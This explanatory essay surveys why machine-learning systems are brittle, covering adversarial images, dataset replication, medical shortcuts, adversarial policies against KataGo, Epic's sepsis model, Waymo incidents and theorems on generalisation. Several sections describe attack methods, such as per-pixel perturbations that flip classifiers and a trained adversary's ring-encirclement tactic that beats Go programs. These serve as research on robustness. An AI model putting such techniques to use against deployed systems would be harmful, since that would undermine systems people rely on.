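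Random changes caused far fewer errors than deliberate ones. In tests on handwritten digits, the researchers made two small networks misread every digit with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same networks. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network classified about half of them correctly.

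The altered digits also caused errors in networks they were not designed for. Changes computed for the larger of the two networks made the smaller one misclassify 20% of digits, and changes computed for the smaller made the larger misclassify 7%. By comparison, much stronger noise had caused no errors. Some altered digits also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different digits. The weakness therefore extended beyond a single training run, and an attacker without access to a network could prepare the attack on a substitute.

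Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small grey picture, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. He raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score the same way. If ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, the total shift is

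ε × m × n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

If he raises or lowers each pixel at random, the effects mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is

ε × m × √n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01

If a model labels a picture "panda" whenever the score is above zero, and a panda picture scores 0.6, the aligned change lowers the score to −0.4 and makes the label wrong. The random change typically leaves the score between 0.59 and 0.61. With a million inputs and weights of the same size, the aligned change would shift the score by 100 and the random one typically by 0.1, so an attacker can shift the score further in pictures with more pixels.

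Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are nearly linear, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether raising it would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. This method is exact on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised that model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network that reads all ten digits, it caused errors on 89.4% of the altered pictures. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so users could not have relied on low confidence to spot them. The changes were visible in both tests, but people could still read the digits.

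The linear explanation doesn't fully describe what happens in a deep network. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of possible inputs, and the explanation depends on a picture and its altered version lying in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption but found that the two pictures lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The sum above still proves that a large number of inputs is enough to create the weakness.

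Ilyas and colleagues found another part of the answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then recorded the wrong labels as correct. To a person, the resulting collection contained dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A second network trained only on this collection labelled ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance. The invisible alterations must therefore contain patterns that are associated with cats and frogs in ordinary photographs. The Dreyfuses had suspected that networks might generalise in this way.

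The obvious fix is to also train the network on altered pictures, computing new ones as the network changes. In Goodfellow's experiment, this adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training on random noise hardly helped, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

Progress in making image classifiers resist such attacks was slow over the next decade. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues studied how this resistance depends on scale. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary networks label nearly all of these pictures correctly when they are unaltered. The researchers' best network labelled 74% correctly when the pictures were altered to fool it. They projected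 that larger networks and more data would slowly raise this to a ceiling of about 90%, and that large gains from scaling alone would be impractical. People also managed only about 90%, because some of the permitted alterations changed what the picture showed. This flaw in the test accounts for the last ten points, but the best network still scored about 16 points below people.

### A new test from the same source

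Image classifiers also lose accuracy on new photographs that, unlike adversarial examples, nobody has altered to fool them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues showed this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by choosing 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original pictures. The photographs came from a similar period, and the workers who checked them had nearly the same instructions as before. Every classifier was less accurate on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

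Many researchers would have expected the cause to be overuse of the old test. Developers had compared their classifiers on the same pictures for years, and may have kept the designs that happened to suit those pictures. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most ground. They lost slightly less than the others, and the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests. The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

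new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and one that scores 80% would score about 69%. The gap falls from nearly 14 points to just over 11. Classifiers that improved on the old test therefore also improved on the new one, but the gap closed slowly. If this linear trend continued, a perfect score on the old test would still mean only 91% on the new one.

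Recht's group traced much of the loss to how people had chosen the pictures. Each worker saw a grid of candidate pictures for a category, such as "bow", and selected those that showed it. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers assembled three versions of the new test from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each.

| How the researchers chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the old test |
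|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The average for the old test was 0.71. A choice that most users of the test would never hear about could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks that came after AlexNet.

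In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each new picture, so a rather unclear picture could get a high frequency if its workers happened to be generous. The pool contained many unclear pictures, and a good number of them entered the new test this way. As a result, the two tests matched in measured frequency but not in true frequency. When they measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

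This weakens the claim that classifiers failed on equally clear photographs, but some brittleness remains, because people did about equally well on both tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also reports a small experiment with adversarial training, the remedy for adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost about as much on new pictures as its old score predicted, so the training didn't help. Later networks trained on captioned pictures from the web did better on several such tests.

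### A network that recognised hospitals

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes the best-known medical case. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, then tested them on other X-rays from those two places and on X-rays from Indiana University.

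About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients in the collection had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients. A network could therefore do well by detecting where an X-ray came from. Zech's group measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

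The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images. One clue was a metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the image.

The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the two hospitals that had supplied its training data. It reached 0.82 in Indiana, where every X-ray came from the same place and the hospital therefore gave no clue to the diagnosis. This drop alone does not prove that the network had used the hospital as a shortcut, since Indiana's patients and machines may have differed in other ways. The researchers then trained new networks on a mix of X-rays in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. These networks did better than networks trained on a balanced mix when tested on further X-rays from the same two hospitals, but no better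 in Indiana.

MYCIN's builders worried about a similar coincidence, a link between E. coli and left-handed patients, but someone reading MYCIN's rules could have found and deleted a rule based on it. A network has millions of weights instead of readable rules, so a shortcut can't be removed this way. The usual test on held-back examples also misses the fault, because those examples contain the same clue. A million more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not help, because the shortcut would work on them too.

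The remedy is data in which hospital and disease are not correlated, so somebody must first suspect the correlation. Testing medical AI at a hospital that supplied no training data has since become common advice. This catches shortcuts that fail at that hospital but misses those that also work there.

### Beating a Go program without playing well

The board game Go seems a far better setting for a robust program, because its rules are fixed and complete, as in a microworld, and a program can generate its own practice games. KataGo, a free Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. With enough search, it is much stronger than any person.

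In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A competent person would see the danger many moves in advance. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses the whole ring.

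The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and people can copy it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

These positions are legal, and KataGo's developer did not leave them out on purpose. They are outside the training distribution only because two copies of a strong program rarely produce them. KataGo trained on a huge number of self-play games, but in nearly all of them both players had the same weakness.

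The developer responded by adding positions with such rings to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested the result in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained an existing attacking program further against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks. Another round of training then produced an attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched 16 times as much per move as in the test of the December version. The new attacker's rings were longer and larger than the original ones.

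Tseng's group also tried several rounds of attack and defence, and replaced KataGo's usual network with one of a different design. Newly trained attackers defeated these defences too, mostly with variants of the same idea.

The fall from 97% to 56% suggests that each repair made the attack harder, but it is not a measured trend, because the three win rates come from different attackers and different amounts of search. More rounds of repair might eventually remove the weakness, which would make it an incremental limit. But the developer had examples of the exact fault, as many further games as his computing power allowed, and a game with only one kind of board. Few builders of other systems have such advantages, and the May 2024 version still lost more than half of its games to a trick that people had known about for over a year. Since people can spot the trick, a limit that applies to every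 system can't explain the weakness.

### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

In laboratory tests of AI systems, the designers choose the inputs and define the right answers, but in a hospital both depend on what the staff are doing. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although few outsiders had tested it.

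*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at a threshold within Epic's recommended range the model gave alerts for 843 of them, or 33%. It gave alerts for 6,971 stays in all, so about seven in eight were false alarms. Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it expected customers to do before using the model.

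Later work at Michigan helped explain the failure. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) scored the same model at different points in a patient's stay. When predictions from the whole stay were included, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, barely better than chance, for predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, an order that suggests the doctor already suspects infection.

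The model's inputs included things that doctors do when they suspect sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. This shortcut is unusual because it still works when the model moves to another hospital, since doctors order antibiotics everywhere. But an alarm is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when these clues are missing. A test on complete records can't reveal this problem unless the testers check when each piece of information became available.

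Michigan had another problem with the model in April 2020, when Covid-19 changed the mix of patients and so many of them set off the alarm that the hospital turned it off (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients can correct for differences that already appear in a hospital's records, but a version trained in 2019 would still have had no Covid-19 patients in its data.

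### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Alphabet's Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go on.

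Waymo's program detects when it is near its limits and hands the question to a person, an ability McCarthy had found missing in expert systems. This works well for one car at one dark traffic signal, and Waymo said it had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, requests came faster than the remote workers could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for replies.

City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026, and The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported the details. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Just over 800 of its cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. Company records listed 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Many of the cars must therefore have stalled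 more than once, although some accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars.

The system could work for years and then fail within hours if many cars needed help at once for the same reason. Suppose that each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time. If their requests are independent, about eight cars need help at any moment, and 70 assistants are far more than enough. If an outage raises the figure to 10%, 80 cars need help at once and a queue begins to form, even though the cars' driving has not changed.

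SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, listed the consequences. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon, who thought that the cars' software had apparently not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is a fair description of each car on its own, but the confirmation requests and the number of people available to answer them were both part of the design. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular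 order. An approach that treats every car as independent cannot work out that order. Testing one car at one dark signal on a track would not reveal either the blocking or the limited capacity to answer requests.

Waymo responded by sending information about regional outages to its whole fleet, so that the cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. This should help in the next power cut, but it did not prevent a different kind of traffic jam on 4 July 2026, when crowds were leaving a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic and some ran out of power and needed towing.

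### Repairs on the road

A system that asks a person for help also depends on that person being right. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US transport safety board's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. The car had been right to stop, but from its route alone it would seem that its software had failed to recognise the bus.

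By then Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behaved around school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer complaining that five of them came after a letter from Waymo about software updates. The company said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025, and the next month it filed a recall, which in this case meant a software change that left the cars on the road. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review had happened after the update. The regulator has not yet determined their causes, and a mistaken answer from a remote assistant would need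 a different fix from a fault in the car.

Waymo's cars had even more trouble with closed freeway lanes. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June after several had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes what followed, based on the regulator's notice. At least eight similar incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

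Construction zones are hard to cover in advance because each one is temporary and crews lay them out differently. The road, lane markings and map may all look the same as the day before, with only a row of cones changing what a driver should do. Waymo reported a second, similar fault in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that cars failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. An officer's raised palm overrides a green light, much as cones override lane markings. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars.

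DEC had maintained XCON in a similar way. Waymo can send a correction to every car at once, but it discovers an unforeseen road layout when a car is already in it, whereas DEC could discover errors on the factory floor. The results on freeways and near school buses suggest that a correction often works better for the reported cases than for the general type of situation. The public record doesn't include the number of closed lanes the cars avoided, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much each update reduced the failure rate.

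Despite these incidents, the cars may be safer overall than human drivers. Waymo's representative told the hearing in San Francisco that, by the company's own figures, its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. Most crashes happen in ordinary driving, when people are tired, drunk or distracted. A car that never has those problems can be much safer on average and still make mistakes at a row of cones that hardly any sober driver would make.

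KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported the state regulators' order on 17 November. The next day, the company suspended driving on interstate highways across the country, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Forty years earlier, the builders of expert systems had similarly advised keeping programs away from situations they couldn't handle. This is the only repair that doesn't require anyone to foresee the next layout of cones, but it works only while the cars stay off freeways.

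## What theorems say about unfamiliar inputs

Suspending freeway driving kept Waymo's cars off one kind of unfamiliar road, but it didn't show whether a better program could have handled those roads. A theorem can help answer that question because it applies to any program that meets its assumptions, including programs nobody has built. Since the 1990s, researchers have proved several theorems about learning that people cite as evidence that brittleness is fundamental. The theorems rest on quite different assumptions, so they differ in what they show about systems that drive cars, read X-rays or chat with people.

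### No free lunch

Suppose a program has to learn when a fire alarm with two sensors should ring, and receives three examples.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Silent |
| On | Off | Ring |
| Off | On | Ring |
| On | On | Not in the training data |

The rules "ring if at least one sensor is on" and "ring if exactly one sensor is on" both fit all three examples, but they give different answers for the fourth case, where both sensors are on. If both rules are equally likely to be the true one, any guess about the fourth case is right half the time.

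The same happens with more unseen cases. Three unseen yes-or-no cases have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. Whatever a program guesses, it gets all three right for one of the eight sets, two right for three of them, one right for three and none right for one. Its average score is

(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5 out of 3

or 50%. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible rules, with each rule equally likely, every learning method makes the same share of errors on cases outside its training data. Developers often choose between methods by testing them on held-back examples and keeping the best, a procedure called cross-validation. On Wolpert's average, keeping the worst would do equally well.

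The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea behind the theorem to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that past experience gives us no reason for conclusions about anything beyond it. The site also lists the theorem's conditions: the labels contain no random errors, and the score is the share of wrong answers on unseen cases.

Wolpert's theorem applies to people as well as programs, so under its assumptions it limits every system. But it explains brittleness poorly, because under those assumptions a program would do no better than chance even on new cases that resembled its training data. AlexNet labelled most new photographs correctly, so the assumptions do not hold for photographs.

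If every rule for labelling inputs is equally likely, nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A list of labels that follows a pattern can be produced by a short program, but a random list has to be written out in full. Nearly all lists are random, since at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 binary digits or more.

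Real data contain patterns that random data lack. Goldblum and his co-authors used trained networks to compress the labels of the image dataset CIFAR-10 and of most of the tables they tried, which would have been practically impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers. They concluded that a single kind of learner with a bias toward simple patterns can do well on many different problems.

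This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out general-purpose learning. It is less reassuring about unfamiliar inputs, because the simple pattern may be the wrong one. For the pneumonia networks, the hospital an X-ray came from was a simple clue that worked very well in the training data. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much with the fire alarm either, since both rules are about equally simple. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner cannot learn from unusual test cases on which a trained model fails.

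Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) raise a philosophical objection to the no-free-lunch theorems, which treat a learning algorithm as working from data alone. On that view, any preference built into the algorithm needs a justification that nobody can give. They argue that many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem, and that learning theory can justify the algorithm relative to that model. An engineer who knows that two active sensors mean a bigger fire can rule out "exactly one" before training starts. The theorems do establish that some such knowledge has to come from outside the training examples, whether from a designer, evolution or other data.

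### A bound on the damage from distribution shift

A developer usually has some idea of how training and use will differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what this can guarantee. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from one group's email and now has to work for a new user. They call the group's email the source and the new user's email the target, and prove that

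target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

The quantity d measures how easy it is to tell the two kinds of email apart, on a scale from 0 to 2. The quantity λ is the error on the source plus the error on the target of the best single rule the learner could have chosen for both.

If the filter misclassifies 5% of the source email, d is 0.20 and λ is 0.03, then

0.05 + 0.20/2 + 0.03 = 0.18

so the filter will misclassify at most 18% of the new user's email. In practice the developer has to estimate d from samples, which adds a further allowance for chance.

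Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of source emails and some fraction of target emails. The quantity d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all such pairs of rules. A developer can estimate d without labels for the new user's email by training another classifier, of a suitable form, to tell source email from target email. If the best such classifier misclassifies 45% of each, which is barely better than guessing, then d = 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.20.

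To prove the bound, suppose the best shared rule errs on 1% of the source and 2% of the target. Whenever the filter and the shared rule disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of the source. By the definition of d, their disagreement on the target can be at most 10 percentage points higher, or 16%. The filter can only be wrong about a target message if the shared rule is also wrong about it or the two disagree, so the filter's error on the target is at most 2% + 16% = 18%.

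The 18% is an upper bound, and the true figure could be 3%. The bound is useless when d is large. For example, a program can tell colour photographs from black-and-white copies every time, so d is close to 2 and the bound exceeds 100%. Yet a classifier that recognises dogs by shape might do equally well on both. The X-rays in Zech's study were just as easy to sort by hospital, which would also make the bound useless, but the pneumonia network still ranked patients fairly well in Indiana. A large bound is therefore not evidence that a system will fail in a new setting, although a small one is evidence that it is safe to move there.

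Showing that failure is unavoidable requires a different kind of theorem, which *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) provides for learners that have labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. No such learner is guaranteed to succeed unless we assume both that the two sets of inputs are similar and that some available rule does well on both. This holds even under covariate shift, when the right answer for each input stays the same.

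The same paper warns that a popular remedy, giving extra weight to the training examples most like the target, can backfire. For some pairs of tasks that a learner cannot tell apart using its data, this reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in the other. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

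These limits apply to every system, including a person, that has only this information. But a doctor who moves to another hospital also has years of other experience and can ask a colleague about the first few patients. A machine could do the equivalent without contradicting the theorems. When Epic advised hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own patients, it was telling them to collect labelled examples from the target.

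### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied much smaller changes to the input in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Their theorem is about how steeply a model's output can change as its input changes. This is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. If L is large, two nearly identical pictures can get very different scores, which makes adversarial examples possible.

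For a model with p adjustable parameters and n training examples, each consisting of d numbers (here the dimension of the input), the theorem states that

L ≥ √(nd / p), roughly

if the model fits its training data too well. "Roughly" covers constants and logarithms. With 60,000 examples of 100 numbers each, a model with 60,000 parameters must have an L of at least about 10. With 6 million parameters the minimum falls to about 1. Fitting n examples in any fashion takes only about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes d times as many.

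A model fits its training data too well when it fits the noise. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect rule will disagree with 3% of the labels. A model whose training error is noticeably below 3% has memorised some of the mistakes.

The proof estimates how likely a smooth function is to match random labels of +1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property known as isoperimetry. It is therefore very unlikely to be near +1 on many of the examples and near −1 on many others. For one function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

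e^p × e^(−nd/L²) = e^(p − nd/L²)

This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the law in another form.

The theorem requires data with the isoperimetry property, some noise in the labels and parameters that are not extremely large. A developer can also avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise, but not by training a small network to copy a large one, a common way to save computing.

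In an estimate they called "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke suggested that a smooth classifier for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained to resist alterations had 100 million to a billion. If the estimate is right, part of the weakness to adversarial examples is an incremental limit, because networks in 2021 were too small. The same reasoning gave 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In earlier experiments, accuracy on altered digits had jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. The estimate matches those results loosely, but much better than the roughly 10,000 parameters that the classical rule of thumb would suggest.

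But the law makes size necessary for robustness, not sufficient. With about nd parameters, there is a smooth function that fits the data by storing every example and blending between them, but training may never find it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work on simplified networks that train only their last layer, some of which remain non-robust at every size. Bartoldson's projections for CIFAR-10 also suggest that size alone is not enough.

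*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the law's condition on the data, but its minimum for L is weaker and lacks the factor d. Peter recovers the full-strength law for a wider family of data, as long as a measure of the model's complexity stays below about 61 times the number of examples. For much larger models, the guaranteed minimum is lower. Peter also reports a July 2026 proof, up to one logarithmic factor, of the conjecture about two-layer networks that started this line of work.

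All these versions concern sensitivity to small changes. Smoothness only ensures that a model gives similar answers for similar scenes, so a perfectly smooth model can still be wrong about a construction zone, and it would then be wrong about similar scenes too.

### Robust agents and causal models

A system that copes with larger changes needs to have learned something about what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this old idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions to get a good outcome, and a causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

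The idea of the proof is to change the environment in controlled ways and watch for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the sky. It gains a point for carrying one if it rains and loses a point if it doesn't, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%. A researcher now tells it that rain is certain with probability q, because someone will seed the clouds, and that otherwise the weather will take its natural course. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is

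q + (1 − q)r

Suppose the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.375. If it decides well, the total must be 50% at that point, so the researcher can infer from its behaviour that r, the chance of rain, is 0.2 (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5).

The researcher then repeats the procedure with the air pressure forced low. If the agent now switches at q = 1/6, r has risen to 0.4, so air pressure influences rain. Finally, the researcher moves a barometer's needle to "low" by hand. If the agent still switches at 0.375, the needle has no influence on rain. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with rain would take its umbrella whenever someone set the needle to "low", and would do badly under that shift. With enough such queries, the researcher can identify every cause that matters for the agent's success.

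The reconstruction is exact in almost every environment if the agent always makes the best decision. If the agent falls slightly short, the reconstructed model may miss some weak influences, and its errors are at worst proportional to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well under these shifts.

The result describes what any robust agent must have learned, however it was built, but it doesn't show that robust agents are impossible. It implies a limit only when combined with the statistical fact that data on how two things vary together generally can't be used to determine which causes the other. A program trained on a million pairs of diseases and symptoms may predict one from the other very well and still lack the information to tell which causes which. If so, no amount of the same kind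 of data will make it robust to every change in either. Among the theorems, this is the clearest case of a limit of a method. The remedies are experiments, data from several different settings, or assumptions about how causes work.

The theorem assumes an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, although the agent may be told what has changed. People don't meet that standard. A driver who can deal with a row of cones might still be baffled by a frozen fuel line. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require less causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much less. It also doesn't cover some changes, such as the appearance of a new variable, so it wouldn't apply to Covid-19.

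Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true of diagnosis and carrying an umbrella, but not of driving. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

The theorem implies that someone could recover a diagram of causes from enough of an agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains anything like such a diagram. There is some direct evidence that networks can learn usable models of this kind without being given them. Richens and Everitt describe a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data.

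### Impossibility claims of 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers make the stronger claim that every possible system will inevitably fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will always "hallucinate", or give false answers as if they were true. One of its proofs uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets.

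Suppose model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, model 2 answers "no" to question 2, and model 3 answers "yes" to question 3. If we define the correct answers as "no", "yes" and "no", each model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an endless list of models, whatever their size or training, as long as a computer could generate the list.

The proof is valid, and it covers any system that a computer can simulate, which may well include people. But its "truth" is a function defined to contradict the models, whereas ordinary facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what a model answers. The theorem therefore rules out a model that would be right whatever the truth turned out to be, much as Wolpert's theorem does, but it allows for a model that makes one mistake in a trillion questions.

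Mohsin and colleagues add that each model can be made to fail infinitely often. But the printed proof contradicts each model only once, because it picks the model by computing k mod (k + 1), which always equals k. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix this error.

Another argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many such cases, someone could add a list of corrections and obtain the program that Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong infinitely often. This argument requires the model to answer "yes" or "no" every time. A cautious system could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops and otherwise reply that it doesn't know. This system would be limited, because it would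 often fail to give an answer, but it would not be brittle, because it would never give a false one.

*The Relativity of AGI* comes closer to brittleness, because it is about changes in the mix of tasks. Its central lemma starts with an agent that fails at least one task. Take 95% of the old mix and make the remaining 5% consist entirely of that task. The agent now fails at least 5% of the time. In general, if the share moved is η,

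new failure rate = (1 − η) × old failure rate + η

The lemma is correct and almost obvious. It applies equally to people. If 5% of the marks in an exam are for multiplying twenty-digit numbers mentally, nearly everyone will lose that 5%.

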